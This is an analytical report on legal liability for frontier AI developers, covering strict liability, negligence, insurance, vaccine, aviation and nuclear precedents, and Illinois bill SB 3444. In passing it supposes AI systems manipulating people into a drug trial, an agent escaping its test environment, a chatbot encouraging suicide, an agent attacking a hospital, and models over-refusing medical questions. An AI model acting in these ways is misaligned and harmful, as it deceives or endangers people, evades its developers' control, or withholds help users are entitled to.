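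A negligence rule reduces the judgment-proof problem but doesn't solve it. The advanced programme costs $40 million more than the basic one. It would save the developer only $25 million in expected damages under strict liability, but could save all $50 million under negligence, which would justify the expense. With the advanced programme in place, the developer's expected payment can't exceed 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million. Avoiding liability would therefore never justify spending another $150 million on the comprehensive programme, even though that would cut expected losses to society by $800 million.

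Shavell's ranking of the two rules also depends on the assumption that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence does. That doesn't happen in the worked example, because taking the cost of A out of the developer's assets lowers the developer's total under strict liability only from 23.7 to 23.6, still more than 22.

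### Vaccines and dynamite

The rabies vaccine injured some patients, and dynamite can injure neighbours, however careful the maker or contractor is. Prosser treated this as a reason to excuse the vaccine's maker, but courts treat it as a reason to make the contractor pay. Under section 20 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

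A developer that proves nobody can make its model safe may avoid strict liability under comment k, but the same proof also helps a plaintiff argue that releasing the model is abnormally dangerous and so subject to strict liability.

Economics can explain part of the difference. If no precaution works, liability can't improve care, so it affects only the activity level. Suppose neither A nor B has any effect, and the model earns its developer 50 a year against the expected loss of 60. A strictly liable developer won't release it. If nobody else benefits, that is the right decision. But if the model is also worth 20 a year to people who don't pay for it, its total benefit is 70, and strict liability keeps a worthwhile product off the market.

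Vaccines are like the second case, since they protect many people who never take them. Blasting is closer to the first, because the contractor's customer pays for most of the benefit. General-purpose models could fit either case. A model that repairs widely used software helps people who never pay for it, while one that writes advertisements probably gives the public much less.

Comment k could in principle handle both cases, because it also requires the product's benefits to justify its risks. A court that estimated the benefits correctly would protect the developer when they were 70 but not when they were 50. But the court would have to value everything a general-purpose model does. California's rule for prescription drugs avoids this valuation by protecting the whole class, and so loses this check on the activity level.

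The law also separates the two rules in other ways. Van der Merwe et al. note that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and usually refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable on this basis for dangerous objects that have left their control. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from improper use. These limits would help a developer whose model weights a criminal had downloaded. They would help much less if an agent broke out of the developer's own test environment, where comment k doesn't apply either.

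Whether AI development would meet the requirement that the activity be uncommon is harder to predict. Only a few companies train frontier models, and van der Merwe and colleagues think this could conceivably bring the activity within the rule. But courts have treated operating a dam and transporting hazardous substances as common, and Shavell explains that even a single gas company's work can count as common if its pipes run everywhere. Ramakrishnan expects the argument for strict liability to weaken as more companies develop dangerous models. Shavell would drop the requirement because it exempts dangerous activities when many people do them, which is also when they cause more accidents. He found no other country that limits strict liability in this way.

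### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development like blasting or keeping a pet tiger. He thinks courts in negligence cases mostly ask how someone carried out an activity, and rarely whether they should have done it at all. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Likewise, a developer could run all the standard tests, release a model that nobody knows how to make safe, and not be found negligent. If it had to pay for any harm however careful it had been, it would have a reason to wait for better methods.

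Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This ruling gives his argument limited support, because almost any frontier model is suitable for someone.

He also thinks a company that defended a dangerous release by saying it could not reduce the danger would risk punitive damages, which punish reckless or malicious conduct. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence in a case about dangerously misaligned behaviour. A developer that relied on comment k would have to make a very similar argument.

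Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a company from causing a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, so he proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that can't find enough volunteers for a risky drug trial and manipulates people into joining. If some of those people suffered severe side effects and sued, the company would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a similar system might do something far worse.

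In the example, the developer with assets of 2,200 would avoid paying 3,800 of the possible loss. If there were ten near misses for every catastrophe, courts could make up the difference by adding 380 to the damages for each near miss. The expected cost of doing nothing would return to 60, and the developer would buy both A and B, provided they prevented near misses as effectively as catastrophes.

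Weil acknowledges that the ratio of near misses to catastrophes matters. With a thousand near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harm up to a thousand times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten, he thinks they probably wouldn't be enough for the most extreme risks. The ratio is also hard to know. If courts set the extra damages at a tenth of the right amount, the developer in the example would still buy A but not B.

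*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024), by Yongmin Chen and Xinyu Hua, reaches a similar result in a formal model of AI-powered products such as self-driving vehicles. The model assumes that some possible losses are too large for full liability to be practical. In that case, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving their products too much autonomy, which can benefit society even if it reduces research and development.

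A well-designed rule of this kind also works for research that reduces AI's risks in general, but it can't produce the best result for research aimed only at extreme risks. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting extreme risks can do better. The worked example suggests why. If B prevented catastrophes but not near misses, it would save the developer with limited assets less than 2 a year, so the developer wouldn't pay 3 for it, however high the damages for near misses were.

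### Benefits that developers don't capture

Strict liability can also affect what a model tells people. Ramakrishnan considers a developer deciding how its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it may train the model to refuse too often, because it pays for the rare cases of harm but receives almost none of the benefit to everyone else who needed the information. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the information was unreasonable.

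Shavell and Weil answer that governments should subsidise activities that benefit outsiders and keep strict liability for harm. A subsidy of 20 a year would solve the simple release problem by making it worthwhile to release the model that was worth 70 in total. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the model answers medical questions, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model refused. The government would have to reward particular kinds of answers in particular circumstances, and he doubts that it could.

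He seems right about information and many cases of misuse. Supporters of strict liability point out that the developer is often the only one who can prevent misuse. The forum post *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* argues that some users of a widely available product will always misuse it, so only its designer can reduce total misuse. The model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) also treats developers as best placed to prevent harm. But a developer that can prevent misuse by making the model refuse may not have good reason to, and it needs some incentive to consider the people it would be refusing.

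The objection is much weaker when a model malfunctions. If a chatbot encourages a delusional user to kill himself, more caution from its developer would not have deprived anyone of anything useful. Ramakrishnan accepts this and is open to strict product liability for clear malfunctions.

### Reasons not to look for dangers

A developer that tests its model carefully may create evidence for the people who later sue it. Ramakrishnan explains that test records can help to prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products are also tempted to avoid testing. Regulators often push those makers to test and disclose, but he sees no comparable regime for AI.

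In theory, strict liability should encourage a developer to find out whether a safety measure works, because the developer pays for the harm that the measure would prevent. According to *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026), Shavell similarly proved in 1992 that strict liability encourages firms to learn about dangers when they can get conclusive evidence at a fixed cost.

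Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make the problem worse, because plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. If a hacker uses a hosted model, the developer's servers may have a log of it, but if he uses downloaded weights, his victims may never discover which model he used. This gives the developer a reason to release the weights, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, releasing them could itself count as careless, but strict liability has no similar rule to discourage it. Economic models that assume the injurer always pays leave this problem out.

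Figueroa and colleagues examine a similar problem with fines and bans. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do, and a regulator can act only once the product is on sale. If the expected harm is not very large, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so evidence of harm can only lead to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. A firm can avoid the ban by proving how harmful its product is, but it then loses all its profit in fines. In both cases the firm has no reason to investigate. To encourage investigation, the law has to make the regulator's decisions worse in some other way, for example by limiting fines when the expected harm is large.

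The economic model is about products that firms can't easily change once somebody has identified the harm, so it fits downloaded weights better than hosted AI models.

Comment k gives developers another reason not to investigate. A developer that has A and is protected by comment k pays 20 a year. If it publishes proof that B works, a court can take B into account, and the developer has to spend 23 to keep its protection, so it would save money by not finding out whether B works. Idaho reduces this problem by holding sellers to what experts in the field know, so a discovery by a university or a competitor counts against them too. But that helps less with research that only the developer can do because nobody else has access to its strongest models.

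Liability can discourage developers from adding safeguards. If courts treated every guardrail failure as a defect because it departed from what the developer intended, a developer that installed guardrails could face claims that a less careful competitor would avoid. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls this a "perfection tax". He proposes that courts instead decide whether the guardrail was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. That would protect a developer whose guardrail occasionally fails, but an injured bystander would not have received the warning.

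### Insurance and contracts

Legislators could require developers to have enough money or insurance to pay for the harm they might cause. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that such rules can improve safety but may also exclude companies that ought to be in the market. In the example, requiring assets of a little over 3,600 would make strict liability produce both A and B, but a smaller company with a useful model might have to close.

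Insurance works best if the insurer can see what the developer does. An insurer that could observe A but not B would charge a developer with A a premium of 10 whether or not it did B, so the developer would skip B. The insurance would also have to be compulsory, because even with both safeguards, a fully insured developer's costs would be 28, compared with 22 if it did nothing and stayed uninsured.

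*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government programme because private insurers can't cover the largest possible losses. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain level of computing power, based on the harm that experts expected. Because developers would pay before any accident, their inability to pay afterwards would no longer weaken their incentives. Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive damages, which might be unconstitutional or lead companies to invest in lawyers instead of safety.

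To set the fees, the government would survey independent experts and the developers. It would reward answers that were more common than respondents predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, each respondent does best by answering honestly if most of the others do. Developers would still want to understate the risks, so the government could leave out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee.

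Trout would spend the fees on safety research, which developers tend to underfund because their competitors benefit from it too. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the usual formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while a project that received $4 million from one developer would get nothing extra. The fees could pay for research like B, which a developer in the example would not fund under negligence.

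The fees are the weaker part of the plan. Trout criticises an American nuclear programme for basing its fees on each plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to be more careful once a plant was built. But Trout recommends making the AI fee depend on computing power. Unless the fee also reflected each developer's safety measures, a careful company and a careless one would pay the same for training runs of the same size.

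Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has broader doubts about liability as a way to govern AI. He compares tort litigation to a casino, in which a few lucky people win large sums, and he expects courts to keep eroding whatever limits legislators place on liability. He also thinks managers tend to put extreme risks out of their minds because the potential losses are so large. If he is right about that, the models above overestimate how much liability deters catastrophes, because they assume developers calculate their expected losses and act on them.

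Ball suggests that developers and their customers divide the losses from most commercial risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. Developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and the contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but Ball doesn't expect them to deal with catastrophes. A florist and a developer can sensibly agree on who pays if an agent orders the wrong flowers, but a hospital that loses its records to an intruder has no contract with the developer, so its compensation would depend on terms that other people had negotiated.

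## What happened in industries that received liability protection

Congress has limited lawsuits against several industries, usually because companies had left the market or refused to enter it. The cases of childhood vaccines, implant materials, small aircraft and nuclear power give some evidence of what companies do once they have protection.

### Childhood vaccines before 1986

In the early 1980s most American children received a whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP), like the one in Kevin Toner's case. In April 1982 a television documentary, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, linked it to brain damage. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, attributes the rise in public concern partly to sensational programmes about injured children. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz*, families filed nine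 product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s.

Two of the three American makers of the DTP vaccine left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Its production problems in 1984 led to a shortage, and federal officials asked doctors to postpone booster doses. The roughly hundredfold price rise that Mosk cited in *Brown* was for this vaccine. Richard Manning's *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994) compared DTP with a vaccine without the pertussis component, and attributed much of the increase to liability.

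Some of these costs may have come from injuries the vaccine didn't cause. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain disorders had supposedly begun with a pertussis vaccination. Eleven had mutations in a gene that can cause severe epilepsy without vaccination. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that fear of lawsuits can drive a product off the market even when that fear is a poor measure of the product's danger.

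### How the Vaccine Act works

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a no-fault compensation program and moved most claims into it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes how it now works:

1. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents a dose into a trust fund. Rizek (2025), in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, explains that the tax applies to each disease the vaccine prevents, so a DTP dose costs $2.25.
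2. An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Until the program has dealt with the petition, they generally can't sue the manufacturer for more than $1,000.
3. The petitioner has to show that the vaccine caused the injury, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon the first symptom must appear. If the petitioner's case matches, the law presumes that the vaccine was responsible unless the government proves another cause. Otherwise the petitioner needs medical evidence.
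4. A special master, an officer of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims who works much like a judge, decides the case. The law allows only eight of them.
5. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. A death brings $250,000. The fund can also pay the lawyers of petitioners who lose, if they had reasonable grounds for filing.
6. The petitioner can accept the judgment and give up the right to sue, or reject it and take the manufacturer to court. They can also withdraw and sue if the special master hasn't decided within 240 days.

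The remaining right to sue is narrow. *Bruesewitz* barred claims about a vaccine's design, and the Act bars claims that the manufacturer should have warned the patient directly. The Act also presumes that a warning was adequate if it followed FDA rules. A family can still sue over a contaminated batch. The Act therefore protects manufacturers more than Idaho's version of comment k does, but it also makes them pay into a fund, which comment k does not.

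The program even covers some bystanders, including parents like the mother in *Givens*, who no longer have to prove that a warning was inadequate.

The tax was originally better designed to encourage safety. In 1988 it was $4.56 a dose for DTP and 29 cents for polio vaccine, roughly in line with what Congress expected injuries from each to cost. Congress replaced these rates with the flat 75 cents in 1997, so a manufacturer that halves its vaccine's rate of side effects no longer pays less tax.

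### What the program has paid

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) counts 30,096 petitions filed between 1988 and August 1, 2026. Of those decided, 13,310 were compensated and 13,360 were dismissed. The program's fund had paid about $5 billion to petitioners and $650 million to lawyers.

These payments are a poor measure of how much harm vaccines do. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Most of the recent petitions concern flu vaccine, which many adults take every year. For petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, the program compensated about two people for every million doses distributed.

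The program is faster than most litigation, but a petition still takes two or three years on average, and more than 3,400 were pending in September 2025. Congress has never raised the $250,000 limits, so inflation has greatly reduced their value. But the fund is financially healthy, with a balance of $4.7 billion in November 2025.

Congress gave the makers of COVID-19 vaccines strong protection from liability, but provided much weaker compensation for people injured by the vaccines. A 2005 law protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs from nearly all suits except those over wilful misconduct. Injured people can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, but officials decide claims without a judge, and the program doesn't pay for lawyers. KFF reports that by March 2026 the program had received 10,981 claims about COVID-19 vaccines, decided 6,827 and found 95 eligible.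 Weaker claims could explain part of the gap between the two programs, but the emergency program also requires stronger proof and has no injury table for these vaccines.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Vaccine Act leaves many decisions to the health secretary. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, has held that post since 2025. In July 2025 he said he was working with the Attorney General to "fix" the Act's compensation program, according to CSPI's *The Straight Shot* (2025). By January 2026 he had removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises on the program, according to STAT's *RFK Jr. is moving to remake a little-known vaccine panel* (2026).

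That month the government also stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. The change could affect liability protection, because a vaccine enters the program only after the government recommends it for "routine administration". No court has interpreted that phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026), a federal judge suspended the new schedule in March, the government appealed in April, and by early May Kennedy had not formally changed the injury table.

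In October, Kennedy began a wider effort to study reported vaccine injuries, which includes a new government clinic. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* still describes a table of 14 injuries across 16 vaccines. The manufacturers' protection is therefore largely intact, but less certain than it was. A similar scheme for AI would need someone to decide which models and injuries it covered, and a later official might decide differently.

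### Whether safer vaccines still came

A safer pertussis vaccine reached American children after the Act. Acellular vaccines contain a few purified parts of the bacterium instead of the whole killed bacterium, and they cause fewer fevers and seizures. Japan adopted them in 1981. The FDA licensed one for booster doses in 1991 and for infants in 1996, and in 1997 the government's vaccine advisers recommended acellular vaccine for every dose.

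So liability protection didn't stop manufacturers from improving the vaccine. It is much harder to know whether it delayed them. American infants waited ten years after the Act for a kind of vaccine that already existed in Japan, and Hannah Bruesewitz received the old kind in 1992. But manufacturers hadn't brought the new vaccine to the American market between 1981 and 1986 either, when their liability was rising.

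Public agencies supplied much of the missing evidence. The National Institutes of Health sponsored large trials in Italy and Sweden, where many children were not receiving pertussis vaccine, so researchers could ethically include an unvaccinated group. In the Italian trial, which Donato Greco and colleagues published in 1996, two acellular vaccines prevented about 84% of cases, compared with 36% for an American whole-cell vaccine. Official recommendations then created demand. Companies no longer feared design lawsuits, but they still had a reason to develop safer vaccines because they could expect doctors to switch to them.

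Many researchers think, however, that the new acellular vaccine protects for less time than the whole-cell vaccine. Nicola Klein and colleagues estimated in 2012 that a child's odds of catching pertussis rose by about 42% each year after the fifth acellular dose. A court comparing the two designs in 1996 would not have had this evidence.

HRSA lists about 4,000 petitions over whole-cell DTP and 889 over the childhood acellular vaccines. The first figure includes injuries from before the program began, so the clinical trials are a better guide to the vaccines' relative safety.

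Regulators also replaced the oral polio vaccine, which was causing eight to ten cases of paralysis a year in the United States. The government's advisers began moving children to an injected vaccine, which can't cause polio, and the change was complete in 2000. The Act required doctors and manufacturers to report certain injuries, and the resulting system helped to catch a harmful rotavirus vaccine within a year. Fifteen reports of bowel obstruction led officials to suspend its use in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.

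The government carried out the Act's other safety duties less fully. The Act required the health secretary to promote safer childhood vaccines, with help from a task force. The task force disbanded in 1998 and the government did not revive it until August 2025, but manufacturers kept their liability protection throughout.

### Liability and new products

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore provide the classic statistical evidence in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). They combined data on American manufacturing businesses in the early 1980s with insurance figures on liability costs in their industries. Higher liability costs went with more research and more new products at low and moderate cost levels, but the relationship reversed at very high levels. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

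The study's explanation is that companies redesign products to avoid being sued, but prefer not to launch new ones once the expected cost of liability gets too high. This result is a good reason to doubt the common claim that any liability hurts innovation. But industries with high liability costs differ from others in ways that statistical controls may not fully capture. The study also counts research and new products, but doesn't measure whether the products were safer. Nobody knows where AI developers would fall on the curve, though companies that release a new model every few weeks don't seem to face liability costs high enough to deter launches.

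Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) compared diseases affected by three federal vaccine policies with similar diseases that were not, and found that the policies led to about 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. One of the policies was the 1986 liability protection. The other two increased demand, by recommending hepatitis B vaccine for infants and by paying for older people's flu shots. Because the result combines all three policies, it can't show how much of the increase came from liability protection alone.

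Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied the opposite change, a sudden rise in liability, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Vitek had sold jaw implants that contained Teflon and broke apart in patients' bodies. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won almost every case but spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

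Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the others. Patenting of implant materials didn't change noticeably, presumably because implants were a very small part of the suppliers' business. Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects a supplier whose material met the implant maker's specifications but leaves the implant maker liable.

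The medical device lawsuits are probably the strongest evidence that liability can suppress useful products, because they affected one group of devices but not similar ones. But patents are an imperfect measure of what reaches patients, and the main estimate is of the effect of rising liability, not the protection that followed.

Like DuPont, a model developer that sells access to a start-up may earn very little from a customer whose product later causes great harm, and it might refuse to serve medical companies for that reason. But DuPont could give up the implant market at almost no cost, while selling access to models is a developer's main business. A model also converses directly with users, so the homework tutor's developer has far more influence over the finished product than DuPont had over Vitek's.

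In an earlier paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that state laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were associated with fewer patents on medical devices. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits may have less reason to buy equipment that prevents mistakes. Liability protection can therefore reduce demand for safety technology as well as encourage new products. A rule that shielded deployers could similarly reduce demand for tools that monitor AI agents.

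### Small aircraft and the effect on accidents

American companies shipped 17,811 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits, many of them over aircraft that were decades old. Under the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, people hurt in a crash generally can't sue the manufacturer of an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once it is 18 years old. The 18-year limit runs separately for each new part, and it doesn't apply to planes on scheduled passenger services.

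Cessna resumed production, and shipments recovered to 2,816 in 2000, still less than a sixth of the 1978 level. Recessions, fuel prices and a large stock of used planes had also hurt sales, so lawsuits caused at most part of the decline.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, used the 18-year limit to study aircraft safety. A plane's design doesn't change when it turns 18, but its owner can no longer recover money from the manufacturer after a crash. Accidents became less likely once planes passed that age. Other data suggested that owners and pilots were taking more care.

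The study measures only the behaviour of the people using the product. The manufacturer designed the plane 18 years earlier, so the study can't show whether the Act makes companies less careful with new designs. The result also depends on pilots having a lot of control over whether they crash. A hospital using someone else's AI model has less control, because it can improve its own security but can't do much about how the model behaves.

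Evidence from hospitals points in the other direction. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, using hospital records to count complications that good care can often prevent. After the caps, safety gradually got worse compared with states that didn't change their rules. The study covers only five states and no products, but hospitals control their own care roughly as developers control their testing.

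In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd studied many kinds of liability reform together and associated those that states passed between 1981 and 2000 with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road accidents. They suggest that liability had raised the prices of medicines, safety equipment and medical care. But states don't choose their laws at random, and some reforms were associated with more deaths. The data also cover so many causes of death that it is hard to attribute the total to changes in how safely companies designed products.

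The safety studies disagree partly because they measure different people's behaviour. Liability protection seems most likely to reduce safety when the protected party controls the danger and nobody else is checking. A frontier AI developer fits that description better than the maker of a 20-year-old Cessna does.

Two exceptions in the aircraft law would matter for AI. The law doesn't block claims by people who were not on board, so if a plane hits a house, the family living there can still sue. A similar rule would preserve the hospital's claim against a developer whose model helped an intruder. The law also withdraws protection from a manufacturer that knowingly misled the aviation regulator about the fault. The time limit would give developers almost no protection, because few models stay on sale for even two years.

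### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best precedent for accidents that could bankrupt the company responsible. In the 1950s insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies would not build reactors without protection against larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy the available insurance and added up to $500 million from the government. Congress later replaced most of the public money with payments from the industry.

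A large reactor must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators of large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation. In return, operators facing claims from a serious accident give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

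Each nuclear plant operator might have to pay for another's accident, so it has a reason to care how the others run their plants. In 1979 the industry set up an institute that inspects every plant and shares its ratings with the companies' insurer. But the shared payments already existed, and the institute came after the accident at Three Mile Island that year, which suggests that the accident mattered at least as much as the payments.

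Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, so the second layer has never had to pay. It would have covered only a small part of the cost of the Fukushima disaster, which Japan's government estimated in 2016 at 21.5 trillion yen, then almost $190 billion.

Economists disagree about how much the cap is worth to operators. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million a year per reactor in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected this to $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008. These figures depend on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened in the United States, and estimates for AI would be even less reliable.

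### What came with the protection

Each of these industries received protection from lawsuits but also had to meet requirements set by Congress or regulators. The table compares those requirements with what American law requires of frontier AI developers.

| Industry | Approval before sale or operation | Reporting of harm | Money for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines | FDA licence | Doctors and manufacturers | No-fault fund, paid for by a tax |
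| COVID-19 vaccines | FDA authorisation or licence | Doctors and manufacturers | Small public program |
| Implant materials | FDA review of the implant | Implant makers and hospitals | Suits against the implant maker |
| Small aircraft | Federal certification of the design | Operators and manufacturers | Suits during the first 18 years |
| Nuclear power | Federal licence | Operators | Required insurance and pooled payments |
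| Frontier AI | None | Some state requirements | Ordinary lawsuits |

Only one of the safeguards exists for frontier AI, and only in part. California's rules on reporting serious incidents took effect in January 2026, but developers don't need a federal licence to release a model, don't pay into a compensation fund and have no general duty to carry insurance. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), some large insurers have started to offer policies for losses from chatbots' invented answers.

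The vaccine record is weak evidence for protecting AI developers now. Manufacturers introduced the acellular pertussis vaccine while they had liability protection, but public agencies helped test it, approved it and recommended it. If an AI developer were protected from design lawsuits today, no agency would do the equivalent work for a safer chatbot. Customers might demand one, but they have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people.

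The compensation program also depends on officials being able to link an injury to a vaccine. Medical records show when a person was vaccinated, and the program's injury table lists known side effects and the period in which they usually appear. A chat log could similarly show that a chatbot encouraged a suicide, though it would not prove what the person would have done otherwise. An injury table would be little help to a hospital that has been hacked and doesn't know whether the intruder used an AI model, or which one.

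*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) and *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) still consider no-fault funds for some AI harms. In her later paper, Tran questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private AI risks when the public benefit is less clear than for vaccination. An industry tax would partly address that objection. Unlike the flat vaccine tax, it could also rise with each developer's record of harm.

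A nuclear-style pool among a few frontier developers would be easier to organise than a fund covering everyone who uses AI, but five developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million. To match the nuclear industry's $16 billion, each would have to promise $3.2 billion, and even that would cover only 8% of the $200 billion loss in Ramakrishnan's example.

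## Bills and statutes on the liability of AI developers

Vaccine makers and nuclear plant operators got protection from lawsuits in return for paying into a fund or pool for the people they might injure. In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill that would protect AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes without requiring them to pay anything. The bill also requires much less of developers than comment k does.

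### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations or $100 million of computing. The bill would shield the developer from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a model caused or "materially enabled" in one of two ways. Either someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

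The definition leaves out nearly all the harms alleged in the current lawsuits, so families like the Raines could still sue. It also leaves out an attack on a hospital if a human hacker directed the model throughout, however large the loss. If an AI agent carried out the same attack alone and did $1 billion of damage, the liability shield would apply.

The bill doesn't specify whether the 100 victims must come from a single event. Helping someone commit suicide is a crime in many states, so if 100 users of one chatbot killed themselves, its developer might argue that the deaths together counted as a critical harm. A judge might well reject that argument.

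A developer gets the protection if:

1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety and security protocol on its website, and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a report at the time of release that summarised its risk assessments and what it did about the risks it found.

The protocol must summarise the developer's tests, its thresholds for unacceptable risk, its safeguards, and how it protects the weights and monitors for harm after release. But the bill sets no minimum standard for any of these. A developer could write that it accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe, estimate the chance at 4%, and release the model while fully complying with its protocol. The developer must follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so it could apparently stop monitoring the model the day after release and keep its protection, unless a court found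 this reckless.

A developer with a substantially similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements that the EU adopts under Article 56 of its AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Or it can sign an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for testing. Complying with another state's similar framework also counts. A new model doesn't need its own protocol and report if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference from a model it has already evaluated.

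These provisions would save companies from repeating the same paperwork, which is sensible. But the federal agency wouldn't have to approve anything, and the developer could keep its protection even if the agency's tests went badly. The drafting is also careless. A developer that takes the European or federal route is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which includes the condition about recklessness. The developer's lawyers could argue that signing the agreement excuses even reckless conduct, though I doubt any drafter intended this.

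### How the bill goes further than comment k

Under the strict reading of comment k, a developer has to prove that nobody knew how to make its model safer and that the model's benefits justified the danger, but SB 3444 requires neither proof. The bill also isn't limited to intended and ordinary use, since it covers chemical attacks that no developer intends. Where comment k requires proper preparation and warnings, SB 3444 requires the protocol and the report, both of which the developer may redact to protect trade secrets.

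The bill also removes negligence claims, which comment k preserves on most readings. In the earlier example, a developer sold a frontier model without classifiers in June 2026. If a customer used the model to make a chemical weapon that injured 150 people, the developer would almost certainly lose the protection of comment k in Arkansas, because a cheap and effective safeguard was already public. Under SB 3444, the developer would win if it had followed a protocol of its own that relied on refusal training alone, unless the victims could prove recklessness.

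Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The victims would have a decent argument, since the company surely knew about its competitor's classifiers. But they would need evidence of what the company's managers knew and thought, which is harder to get than evidence that a safer design existed. If they lost, they could sue the attacker, who probably couldn't pay. They could also sue any company that had built its service on the model, because the bill protects only developers.

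In the worked example with a 1% annual chance of a $6 billion loss, a shield of this kind removed the developer's financial reason to buy either safeguard. The exception for recklessness would restore some reason to buy the well-known safeguard, but it wouldn't give the developer a reason to fund alignment research whose value a court can't judge.

The bill would remove the threat of damages in some cases where it still deters developers, because it applies to losses starting at $1 billion, which the largest developers could pay. A supporter could fairly answer that liability does little to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer anyway. That is true of a much larger loss, such as $200 billion.

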